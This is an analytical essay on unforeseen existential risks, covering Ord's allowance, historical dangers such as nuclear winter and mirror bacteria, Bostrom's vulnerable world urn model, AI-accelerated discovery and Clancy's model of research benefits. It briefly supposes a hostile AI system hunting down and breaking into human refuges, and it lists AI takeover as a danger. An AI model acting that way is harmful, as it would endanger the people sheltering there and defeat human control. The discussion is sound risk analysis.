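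Suppose a programme of food research, refuges and stored knowledge could halve the chance of an existential catastrophe from pandemics, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters. Ord's estimates for these risks add up to about 3.7 percent, so the programme would remove about 1.8 percentage points. If it also halved his 3.3 percent for unforeseen risks, it would remove another 1.7 points and be almost twice as valuable. With Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate of 0.1 percent for unforeseen risks, the extra benefit would be only 0.05 points. Which estimate is closer therefore matters in deciding how large the programme should be.

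### Catastrophes that stockpiles can't stop

That calculation assumes that people could survive and recover from any unforeseen catastrophe. If that is true of only half of them, the extra benefit using Ord's figure falls to about 0.8 points. Nobody knows the right share, so an advocate of resilience who avoids estimating the probability of unforeseen risks still has to guess what those risks will be like.

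Resilience helps most when a disaster does its damage and then stops, and much less when the cause keeps acting against the survivors, as it would with some of the named risks. A refuge might protect people from a pandemic, but a hostile AI system more capable than humans could look for the refuge and break in. Stored food does nothing to end a permanent dictatorship, and might help the dictator survive a crisis that would otherwise have ended the regime.

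Measures that detect danger early can have the same drawback. Pamlin and Armstrong suggested smart sensors and surveillance as one way to notice unknown risks before they grow. Such a system might detect an unfamiliar pathogen or a secret weapons project, but it could also help a government make its power permanent. Their other suggestions (better risk assessment, more research and international coordination) seem less dangerous in this respect.

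Ord's own recommendation is broader than stockpiles. He wrote in *The Precipice* that nobody can work on unforeseen risks directly, but people may still lower them through "broader efforts to create a world that takes its future seriously". Such a world might have institutions that examine new technologies before they spread, and states that can agree to stop when something looks dangerous. These efforts could prevent a hostile AI or a dictatorship as well as a pandemic. Their success is much harder to measure than a stockpile's, because officials can count stored meals but may need decades to find out whether an institution has made anyone more careful.

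### What a large residual would change

Ord also proposed that if existential risks are all equally easy to reduce, or nobody knows which is easiest, each should get resources in proportion to the risk it adds. On the figures in his table, unforeseen risks would get about 18 percent of the resources and nuclear war about half a percent.

Few people would follow the rule that far, because the risks aren't equally easy to reduce. Someone worried about engineered pandemics can screen orders for synthetic DNA or improve masks. There is no comparable list of tasks for unforeseen risks. People also neglect many known dangers, so there is plenty of useful work to do on those.

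A large estimate for unforeseen risks still makes general work more attractive. A programme that reduced every risk in Ord's table by 1 percent of its current size would remove about 0.19 percentage points of risk, while one that reduced only engineered pandemics by 5 percent would remove about 0.17. Without the row for unforeseen risks, the general programme would remove only 0.16 points, less than the pandemic programme. It would also remove less if Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for unforeseen risks replaced Ord's. The 1 and 5 percent reductions are invented, but the example shows that someone choosing between the two kinds of work may need an estimate for unforeseen risks, even a poor one.

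If most unforeseen dangers will come from technologies that arrive late in the century, a donor could invest money now and spend it when the dangers are clearer. That plan fails if the danger becomes clear too late, or if it comes from something already in use. Humanity may also become much more careful before the new technologies arrive, but this would be a reason to give unforeseen risks less attention now only if it would happen without people working on those risks today.

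A large risk that unforeseen dangers will end humanity's future can weaken the case for reducing named risks. If that risk stayed at 1 in 30 per century forever, humanity could expect to last only about 30 more centuries. Preventing a catastrophe from AI would then save a much shorter future than if the other dangers eventually went away. Ord avoids this conclusion because he expects the total risk to fall as humanity learns to manage it. Anyone who doesn't expect this should put more weight on lasting changes that reduce risk in every century.

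Another option is to search for new dangers, which can work even for technologies that don't exist yet. People described the risks of superintelligent AI and molecular nanotechnology long before anyone could build either. Once someone describes a danger, others can study it and prepare for it specifically, as scientists might have done with tests for a new coronavirus after the 2016 exercise.

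## Whether the history of newly recognised dangers supports an allowance

Ord's case for an allowance rests mainly on a thought experiment. In *The Precipice* he imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, and concludes that they "would have missed most of the risks covered in this book". Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938. Ord dates the first serious discussion of artificial intelligence to the 1950s and the first genetic engineering to the 1960s. Global warming had been a hypothesis since 1896, but few scientists supported it before the 1960s.

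AI and engineered pandemics account for about 98 percent of the risk Ord assigns to named causes, so a 1930 list without them would have left out nearly all of that risk. However, a century-long forecast made in 1930 would have run only to 2030, while Ord's runs to about 2120. His figures can give a rough idea of the right allowance in 1930. Nuclear war and climate change contribute about 0.1 percent each. Spreading his 13.3 percent for AI and engineered pandemics evenly over the century adds 1.3 percentage points before 2030. The total is about 1.5 percent, or 1 in 65, which is about half the allowance he makes today.

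Anyone who thinks the Cold War was unusually dangerous, or who expects dangerous AI before 2030, would want a higher figure. But the calculation shows that a list can omit most of the dangers that matter later without omitting much risk in its own century.

Some of the missing dangers had also appeared in fiction. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and artificial workers wipe out almost all of humanity in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* These dangers were unlisted in 1930 rather than unforeseen, because a panel of scientists would probably have wrongly dismissed them as too unlikely to mention.

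### How badly experts misjudged new technology

Real forecasts from the period seem to support Ord. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine", and in the usual telling Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and built the first reactor within four years. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and he and his brother flew two years later.

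*Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird's reply to Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that each of the stories they both use is weaker than it sounds. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, so the prediction helped bring about its own failure. Rutherford may even have been hiding what he saw as a possible weapon. Asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten percent, which could have been a good estimate. The evidence for Wright's prediction is a speech he gave in 1908, when the prediction made his success sound more remarkable.

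Aird also objected to how people choose such examples. Someone looking for bad forecasts could probably find four whether experts are right 99 percent of the time or 1 percent of the time. The examples therefore show that a confident dismissal can be wrong, but not how often. But if history contains about a hundred technologies as important as flight and nuclear power, and those two really did surprise nearly everyone, then at least 2 percent of major technologies arrive unexpectedly.

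Aird agrees with Ord that nobody should rely on an expert's dismissal when human survival is at stake. But Rutherford and Fermi were judging an idea they already knew about, and an allowance for unforeseen dangers wouldn't correct an underestimate of a named one.

### A dated record

A better test would record when each danger became possible, when people recognised it and whether it later seemed more or less serious. Most of the dates below come from Ord's book and his interview with Wiblin and colleagues.

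| Danger | Possible since | Recognised | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Always | 1960 (craters), 1980 (dinosaur extinction) | Much lower |
| Ignition of the atmosphere by a bomb | 1945, if at all | 1940s | Close to zero |
| Fallout from nuclear war | After 1945 | 1950s | Deadly, but not enough for extinction |
| Nuclear winter | After 1945 | 1982–83 | Severe, but extinction now looks unlikely |
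| Ozone loss | 1930s | 1974 | Much lower since a 1987 treaty |
| Global warming | Nineteenth century | Suggested in 1896, widely recognised in the 1980s | Confirmed, though its worst outcomes remain uncertain |
| Engineered pathogens | 1960s or 1970s | 1970s | Higher, but disputed |
| AI takeover | No agreed date | 1950s | Higher, but disputed |
| Collider disasters | About 2000, if at all | 1980s and 1990s | Close to zero |
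| Mirror bacteria | Not yet | 1992 (a letter), 2024 (a full study) | Higher, but untested |

The assessment of asteroid risk changed quickly. Until 1960 scientists debated whether the Earth's large craters were volcanic. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and astronomers later began a systematic search of the sky. The chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million. For the next century it is at least a hundred times lower, because astronomers have plotted the paths of the known ones and none is on course to hit.

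Ozone-destroying chemicals were on sale for about 40 years before anyone noticed the danger, whereas people described AI takeover and mirror bacteria before either was possible. This contrast doesn't show that foresight has improved, because a list of dangers from future technology can contain only the ones somebody has foreseen. It would look like a record of good foresight however many others people had missed.

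### Nuclear winter

The 38-year delay in recognising nuclear winter slightly overstates how long the danger was overlooked, because the few bombs that existed in 1945 could not have darkened the sky. However, the superpowers had thousands of weapons long before 1982.

Before scientists recognised nuclear winter, people already feared that nuclear war might end humanity, mainly through radioactive fallout. Scientists later concluded that fallout from even the largest Cold War arsenals would not have done so. An assessor in 1960 who gave nuclear war a high probability of ending humanity because of fallout would have accidentally covered the risk from nuclear winter, without any allowance for unforeseen risks.

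Nuclear winter also came to look less severe. Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who proposed it, thought it could cause extinction. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the researchers who study it now don't see how it could, and that it is hard to explain why civilisation would collapse in a place like New Zealand, which could do a lot of fishing. Before he looked into nuclear war, he had expected to give it a higher risk estimate. He settled on a 5 percent chance of a full-scale war this century and a 2 percent chance that such a war would destroy humanity's potential, which gives 1 in 1,000. Much of his remaining worry is that scientists could have missed another effect as important as nuclear winter.

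### Mirror bacteria

The most striking danger recognised since Ord published his table is the mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems rely heavily on the shapes of molecules, so they might not recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

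In December 2024 more than 30 scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had previously regarded making a mirror organism as a long-term goal, and the group thought nobody would be able to do so for at least a decade. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* quotes their conclusion that nobody should create one "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance". The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* quotes David Relman, one of the group, as saying that widespread mirror bacteria could lead to "widespread extinctions".

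Institutions responded quickly. Several American funders said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In February 2026 the World Health Organization called catastrophic harm plausible, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues advised American policymakers to start on laws and treaties early, because these take a long time, and to treat countermeasures only as a limited fallback.

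At first sight this is just what Ord's argument predicts. Four years after his table appeared, scientists warned of a possible catastrophe that had no row of its own. But the idea wasn't new. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, to a workshop at the US National Academies, traced it to a letter in *Science* in 1992. The letter noted that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from ordinary life, and urged anyone hoping to make it to think carefully first. *WIRED* magazine raised a similar worry in 2010. In 2020, then, mirror bacteria were an unlisted risk that specialists had not yet examined closely. (Which row should include them now is a separate question.)

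Nobody knows how dangerous mirror life would be. British scientific advisers have pointed out that a mirrored structure might help a bacterium evade immune systems but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still describes mirror life as hypothetical. If funders and governments prevent anyone from making it, the warning will have removed most of the risk. A newly recognised danger can therefore add little to the century's total risk, even if it would be terrible were it to occur.

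### Dangers that faded

People who write about existential risk concentrate on dangers that still look serious, so a reader who counts only those will think that every alarming discovery turned out to be a serious danger.

During the Manhattan Project, physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might start a reaction that burned up the atmosphere or the oceans. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, describes the analysis by Konopinski and colleagues that fairly definitively refuted the idea. Yet Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The analysis contains no such figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had invented the figure and that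 it was "far, far too large".

Piet Hut and Martin Rees later considered whether a particle collider could cause empty space to fall into a lower-energy state, which would destroy the Earth and eventually all ordinary matter. They concluded that natural collisions were much more likely to have caused this already than any foreseeable machine was to cause it.

The scare over strangelets, hypothetical matter that might convert the Earth into more of the same, was resolved less clearly. Kent reports that Busza and colleagues used the Moon's long survival to calculate limits on the risk. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 over the collider's ten-year life left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they withdrew the claim and relied on theoretical arguments, which they considered sufficient on their own. They may well have been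 right, but the American government had already approved the collider partly on the basis of the first version.

Unlike these false alarms, ozone loss was a real danger, and it fell because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible. Treating every danger that declined as exaggerated would lead to underestimating the severity of new ones. The historical record also lacks the worst possible cases, because nobody would have survived to record an overlooked danger that killed everyone.

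### Whether the trend will continue

Some people see a trend in this history. Natural hazards, which have always existed, carry very little risk. The dangers that appeared in the twentieth century seem worse, and those expected from future technology seem worse still. If the pattern continues, the greatest dangers are ones nobody has discovered yet. This argument goes further than Ord does, since he attributes most of the risk to known dangers.

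The list of existential risks might already be complete, at least in outline, as Wiblin suggested to Ord. An exhaustive classification would help settle this, but a useful one is hard to write. A heading such as "biology" covers many risks without describing any of them. Headings specific enough to study, such as a molecule that stops every living cell from working or a worldwide loss of interest in having children, soon become numerous.

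New dangers may also look large only because they have no long record, like the one for asteroids, to bring the estimates down. Suppose people first give every new danger a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Later research confirms that figure for one in ten of them and lowers the others to 0.01 percent. The average is then

(0.1 × 3%) + (0.9 × 0.01%) = 0.31%

The first estimates were about ten times too high on average, so the newest dangers would look the worst even if technology were not becoming more dangerous. A careful forecaster would initially estimate the risk from each danger at about 0.3 percent. That estimate would still fall in nine cases out of ten and rise tenfold in the other.

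The historical record fits this objection fairly well. Asteroid impacts, fallout, atmospheric ignition and collider disasters all came to look less threatening once researchers could check them. The dangers that have come to look worse include AI takeover, engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria, and researchers have few good ways to test how likely these are to cause extinction.

But evidence doesn't always make a danger look less serious. Observations confirmed ozone loss and global warming. Ord expected to show fairly clearly that climate change posed little existential risk, but found this harder than he had thought. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. Human-made danger almost certainly rose in the twentieth century, even if people exaggerate how steeply it is still rising.

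AI could also be the peak of the trend. Few technologies could be more dangerous than one that took control of the future away from humans, and an AI system that served humans well might protect them from later dangers. But this is a reason to expect less risk from unforeseen dangers only if powerful AI arrives before them.

### How many dangers, and how severe

To turn this history into an allowance, an assessor needs both the number of new dangers in a century and the chance that each causes an existential catastrophe. Treating the dangers as independent gives these totals:

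| New dangers in a century | 0.1% chance each | 3% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 16.7% |
| 12 | 1.2% | 30.6% |

Doubling the number of dangers roughly doubles the total risk, but raising the chance that each one causes an existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 3 percent multiplies the total by 25 to 30. That chance is also much more uncertain than the number of dangers. Historians might disagree by a factor of two or three about how many dangers people recognised in the last century, while estimates of the risk from a single danger, such as engineered pandemics, can differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

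Six new dangers would produce Ord's 1 in 30 if each had a 0.56 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. They would produce nearly the same total if five had a 0.1 percent chance and the sixth a 3 percent chance. His allowance could therefore be right even if only one in six discoveries were very serious.

Whether even one in six has been that serious depends on the dangers people know least about. Nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and AI are the main human-made dangers that the scientists of 1930 would have missed, and Ord's estimates for them combine to about 13 percent. Someone who expected four more dangers of the same severity in the next century would set an allowance four times Ord's 1 in 30. Without AI and engineered pandemics, the combined figure is only 0.2 percent, so whether the history supports 1 in 30 depends almost entirely on how serious the reader thinks those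 two dangers are.

New dangers also won't all be possible for the whole century. If six dangers would each carry a 3 percent risk over a full century but were possible for only half of it, their combined risk would fall from 16.7 to about 8.7 percent.

### What a discovery curve would need

The graph Ord suggested of when people recognised each danger would need a rule for what counts as one danger. The record above lists fallout and nuclear winter separately, but someone could reasonably count both as nuclear war. Splitting a danger in two raises the count without changing the total risk, provided the assessor divides the probability between the parts.

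A graph of when dangers were discovered would need separate dates for the first description and the first serious study of each one. Mirror bacteria could appear in 1992 or 2024, and global warming in 1896 or the 1980s. Discoveries would seem to be slowing down if the graph used the earlier dates, but continuing without slowing if it used the later ones.

Researchers would have to collect examples of dangers from documents written at the time, such as journals and government reports, since modern books leave out many scares that faded. They would also have to adjust for how much effort went into looking for dangers, since far more researchers study existential risk now than in 1950.

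Assessors could study the severity of newly recognised dangers by comparing estimates made at a fixed interval after each discovery, perhaps 20 years. Otherwise, concern about a danger recognised in 1980 would have had decades to fade, while concern about one recognised in 2024 would have had almost no time. Few numerical estimates exist from before this century, however, so much of the comparison would depend on interpreting words like "remote".

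A simpler test is to check which dangers an older list missed. The 2008 conference survey already asked about AI, nanotechnology, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Of the dangers in the dated record, only mirror bacteria have become a serious concern since then, and a disaster involving them might count as an engineered pandemic. One new danger in 18 years is consistent with a rate of about six a century, but it is also statistically compatible with anything from one every 700 years to about 30 a century. The test would therefore need several older lists to show much.

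## Whether faster discovery creates more unforeseen risk

A rate of about six newly recognised dangers a century assumes that research continues at roughly its past pace. But dangers from new technology depend on discoveries, and AI may soon let scientists make a century's worth of discoveries in much less time. An allowance for unforeseen risks based on a rate per century could then be too small.

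Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but people keep inventing things and can't uninvent them.

Bostrom attributes this safety to luck rather than careful policy ("We have just been lucky"), and his main evidence is the atomic bomb. When Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough. In that world, Szilard could not have warned other physicists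 without spreading the secret, and it would have been impractical for governments to confiscate all the glass.

He also thinks it was lucky that physicists made their mistake in predicting the force of the Castle Bravo test rather than in the earlier calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

These examples show that humanity's safety depended on facts nobody controlled, but they don't show that disaster was likely. Someone who crosses a quiet road without looking is also relying on luck, but will usually be fine.

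### The hypothesis behind the urn

Bostrom's formal claim is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems when countries' vital security interests conflict.
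- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true even if the risk of existential catastrophe were small. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but mostly uses this weaker one. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

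### Four kinds of vulnerability

In the "easy nukes" case (Type-1), a weapon becomes so easy to make that somebody will use it. A more destructive weapon doesn't have to be as easy to make to pose the same danger. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same group could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people willing to use such weapons might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because one user is enough if the weapon is sufficiently destructive.

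A "safe first strike" (Type-2a) would give powerful states a reason to cause the destruction. During the Cold War, each superpower could use missile submarines to retaliate after an attack. If a new technology had made those submarines easy to track, whichever side struck first might have expected to escape retaliation. Each government would then have had reason to fear an imminent attack from the other.

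In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), millions of people each do a little harm, for example by driving or running a factory. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the world warms by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. He suspects that half of humanity would take a harmful action like this if it saved each person less than 1 percent of their annual income.

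The last kind, "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), is an accident in which a physics experiment destroys the planet. Bostrom counts only cases where even well-coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. He excludes gambles that people took only because of rivalry.

An accident of this kind has to be unforeseen, or at least badly underestimated. The other three could be missing from a list written today and still become obvious to everyone once the technology exists.

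### How many draws, and how dangerous

Suppose each major discovery independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being ruinous. The chance that at least one of *n* discoveries is ruinous is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This gives about 3 percent for 30 discoveries and 26 percent for 300. If "ruinous" means devastation in Bostrom's sense, an assessor must also estimate how often devastation would be permanent. If it were permanent one time in ten, 300 discoveries would carry an existential risk of about 3 percent.

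The 0.1 percent is invented, and the formula assumes that one safe discovery tells us nothing about the next. That isn't so if we are unsure what the urn contains. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that it has no black balls, and a 10 percent chance that one ball in a hundred is black. The average risk per draw is still 0.1 percent, but the totals are very different:

| Major discoveries | Every draw has a 0.1% risk | Only a 10% chance that the urn has black balls |
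|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 10.0% |

In the last column the risk cannot exceed 10 percent, because further draws from an urn without black balls add no risk. Someone who doubts the vulnerable world hypothesis should therefore expect the risk to level off as discoveries accumulate.

Humanity's record so far is only weak evidence about the risk per discovery. If humanity has already made 300 comparable discoveries, a 1 percent risk of ruin from each would have left about a 5 percent chance of avoiding ruin, so a risk that high looks unlikely. With a 0.1 percent risk, the chance would have been 74 percent, so we can't tell from the record whether the true risk is 0.1 percent or zero. The survivorship bias discussed earlier weakens this evidence further.

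The risk per discovery may also change. If the second 150 of 300 discoveries were twice as dangerous as the first, the total risk would rise from 26 to 36 percent. But researchers may be able to recognise and avoid some dangerous work. If they avoided half of the ruinous discoveries, the total risk would fall from 26 to about 14 percent.

Bostrom accepts that the simple urn leaves this out, since nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it. He suggests imagining balls with different textures, some of which hint at danger. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because it could make bombs easier to build while only slightly reducing the cost of nuclear power. He also imagines strings between the balls, so that drawing one pulls out others. Dangerous discoveries might then come in clusters, which is another reason not to treat them as independent.

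The mathematician John von Neumann was more pessimistic about choosing safe research. He wrote in 1955 that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). He thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely connected, and that secrecy would delay the harmful ones by perhaps five years. His argument counts against trying to avoid whole fields, but less against avoiding a narrow technique such as laser enrichment. Avoidance also can't help with an accident nobody foresees.

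A more basic problem with the metaphor is that it treats a technology's danger as fixed, like the colour of a ball. By Bostrom's own definition, whether a technology devastates civilisation depends partly on policing and international cooperation. The same weapon could be a black ball in one century and a grey one in the next, so assessors have no fixed proportion of black balls to estimate.

### A century of research in a decade

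MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They discuss the challenges this would bring, including highly destructive technologies, AI takeover and extreme concentrations of power. Forethought's summary of the paper describes such compression as likely even under conservative assumptions and puts the growth in AI's cognitive labour at more than twentyfold a year.

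According to the online introduction to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, very rapid progress should follow once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. This forecast doesn't require AI systems to improve themselves, and it applies even if the computing power behind AI stops growing soon and efficiency improves more slowly. However, chemists would still have to run reactions and doctors would still have to follow patients, so the number of discoveries, including dangerous ones, could rise much more slowly than the amount of AI labour.

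Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects similar compression. His essay appeared on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, devotes the last of his five categories of risk to unforeseen effects, and calls it "a catchall for unknown unknowns". He is thinking especially of harm that follows indirectly when AI speeds up science. He gives three examples:

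- Rapid advances in biology could go wrong, for instance if attempts to make people more intelligent also made them unstable or hungry for power.
- AI could change daily life in unhealthy ways, through addiction, new religions or systems that tell people what to do at every moment.
- People could struggle to find a purpose when machines do everything better.

Amodei has described these dangers, so they are foreseen, but they would be unlisted in a table like Ord's, which has no separate row for any of them. He offers them as examples of a category that he can't list in full and doesn't assign a probability. Most seem more likely to lead to dystopia than to extinction, and it would be hard to tell when one had become permanent.

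Kahn recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. But Amodei offers little against unknown unknowns beyond the hope that people can use trustworthy AI to anticipate and prevent them, and he says this isn't guaranteed.

Amodei also describes how AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. It wrote much of the company's code and was "substantially accelerating" work on the next generation of models. He thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successors without human help. He has seen this work firsthand, but he runs a company that sells AI, and the essay gives no measured rate of acceleration. Faster work on AI models is also weak evidence that AI will speed up research in chemistry or physics. Amodei notes that the speed of the physical world may limit what AI can do.

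If humanity did a century's worth of research in one decade of the next hundred years and kept to the normal pace in the other nine, it would do 190 years' worth in total. That would raise Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks from 1 in 30, or 3.3 percent, to 6.2 percent. If the tenfold pace lasted the whole hundred years, the figure would be 29 percent. Both calculations assume that every unforeseen risk comes from new discoveries and that the danger per discovery stays constant. They may also count the effect of AI twice, because Ord already thought AI had an even chance of surpassing human intelligence this century when he made his estimate.

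Faster discovery would also leave less time to respond to new dangers. Governments agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals 13 years after scientists recognised the danger. At ten times the usual pace, 13 years' worth of discoveries would arrive in about 16 months, and nothing suggests that diplomacy would speed up to match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of consequential decisions that come in quick succession and are hard to reverse. Bostrom thinks the warning time for some discoveries could be as short as hours or days, while the institutions needed to contain them would take years to build.

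### Clancy's model of the benefits and dangers

Faster research also cures diseases and raises incomes, and anyone arguing for slowing it has to account for those benefits. Clancy, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause would leave people slightly poorer and less healthy later on, but it would also delay by a year the start of a "time of perils", when small groups can engineer deadly viruses.

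He introduces the trade-off through a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. Let *U* be the value of one lifetime and *d* the extra chance of dying in each year of the time of perils. One more perilous year costs 2*dU*, because a child who dies will never have the grandchild. Research takes decades to help most people, so only the grandchild benefits, by a fraction *x* from higher income and a fraction *y* from longer life. The costs and benefits are equal when

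*d* = (*x* + *y*) / 2

Clancy estimates *x* at 0.125 percent and *y* at 0.261 percent. An extra year of science is therefore worth having if it adds less than about 0.19 percentage points to the annual risk of death.

His full model adds up the welfare of everyone alive now and in the future. These are its main assumptions, with the risks derived from the forecasting tournament described earlier:

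| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Start of the time of perils | about 2038 |
| Delay before research benefits the average person | 74 years |
| Annual growth in income per person | 1% |
| Growth in the year affected by a pause | 0.75% |
| Share of gains in life expectancy due to science | 56% |
| Annual chance that past trends stop being a useful guide | 2% |
| Added annual risk of death, superforecasters | 0.0021% |
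| Added annual risk of death, experts | 0.0385% |
| Added annual risk of extinction, superforecasters | 0.00016% |
| Added annual risk of extinction, experts | 0.023% |

If extinction is ignored, the benefits of science easily outweigh the risks. In the simplest version of the model, using the superforecasters' figures, a dollar spent on research does 326 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. With the experts' figures, it does 239 times as much. The added risk of death would have to reach about 0.15 percent a year, four times the experts' estimate, to cancel the benefits. In Clancy's preferred version, which treats health more realistically, the return is about 70 times and the break-even risk is 0.12 percent a year.

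Extinction changes the answer because it would also destroy the value of everything that might come later. Clancy measures that value in years of welfare for today's whole population. In his more realistic model, pausing science is better if the future beyond the present era is worth more than 95 such years on the experts' figures, or about 19,000 on the superforecasters'. The choice therefore depends mainly on which forecasters to believe and how much the distant future matters.

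Clancy models only engineered pandemics, a risk already foreseen, and acknowledges that there is little evidence about how bad uninvented technologies will be. Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks is equivalent to about 0.034 percent a year, higher than the experts' figure for extinction by engineered pathogens. If an extra year of science brought all of that risk forward by a year, adding it to the superforecasters' figures would lower their break-even value from about 19,000 years to less than 100. That assumption is pessimistic, because some unforeseen dangers will come from things already in use or from companies that a pause in public research would barely affect. But the calculation shows that including unforeseen risks could reverse the model's conclusion.

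A pause would also fail to delay the danger if scientists had already published the knowledge that creates it. Clancy finds that more science is always worthwhile in that case, because stopping would only lose the benefits.

### Whether protection keeps up

Some discoveries make others less dangerous. Bostrom considers a vulnerability closed when people can afford a technology that prevents unacceptable damage. He therefore recommends developing protective technologies before destructive ones, or at least shortening the gap between them.

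Faster research could shorten the gap between a new weapon and the defence against it. Suppose the weapon carries a 0.5 percent annual risk of catastrophe until a defence arrives ten years later, for a total risk of 4.9 percent. If everything happened ten times faster, the gap would be one year and the total risk 0.5 percent. But if building and distributing the defence still took eight years, the total would fall only to 3.9 percent.

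Clancy describes a related argument based on Leopold Aschenbrenner's model of economic growth in a dangerous world. In the model, people spend a larger share of their resources on safety as they become richer. Faster growth may therefore raise the annual risk but still reduce the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. For example, a 0.1 percent annual risk adds up to 4.9 percent over 50 years, while a 0.3 percent annual risk adds up to 3 percent over ten years.

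Some evidence suggests that research moves towards safety. America's National Institutes of Health tends to spend more on diseases that kill more people. Its institute for infectious diseases received large funding increases in response to AIDS and later to fears of bioterrorism, and Covid attracted even more research than its expected death toll would suggest. In each case, however, researchers knew what they were trying to stop. Work aimed at an unforeseen danger can't begin until somebody notices it, though general tools such as disease surveillance would already help.

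Clancy also calculated how much safer extra research would have to make humanity to offset an earlier start to the time of perils. His assumptions imply that this period would last about 50 years on average, so starting it a year earlier adds about 2 percent to humanity's exposure. The research would therefore have to reduce the extinction risk in each year of the period by about 2 percent. He estimates that a year of science usually reduces ordinary mortality by only about 0.26 percent. Unless research is much better at preventing extinction than ordinary deaths, faster research slightly increases total extinction risk in his model.

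A capable AI system that served humans well might lower the risk from every cause, including natural ones, by checking the safety of experiments, designing vaccines and looking for dangers that people had missed. It would have to be trustworthy and available before the most dangerous discoveries were made. Similar systems could also help someone develop a weapon, and any defences they designed would protect people only once they were built and put into use.

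Governments could instead try to use much stronger policing and global governance to close the gaps Bostrom describes. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. Such a system might stop a terrorist with an easy-to-make weapon, but Bostrom admits it could also protect a despotic regime from rebellion.

### More risk this century, or the same risk sooner

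An estimate of risk before a fixed date rises if faster discovery moves later risk ahead of that date. Suppose humanity will make 300 major discoveries over the next three centuries, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being ruinous. At a steady pace, the risk in the first century is about 9.5 percent. If AI compresses all 300 discoveries into that century, the risk in that century rises to 26 percent, but the total over three centuries stays at 26 percent.

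Acceleration may also change the total long-run risk, depending on the kind of danger. The risk of an accident like the strangelet scenario comes mainly from running the experiment, so speed makes little difference unless people check less carefully when they hurry. The risk from a weapon that is easy to make grows with each year the weapon exists without a defence. Acceleration reduces that risk if defences and institutions speed up as much as the weapons do, and increases it if they lag behind.

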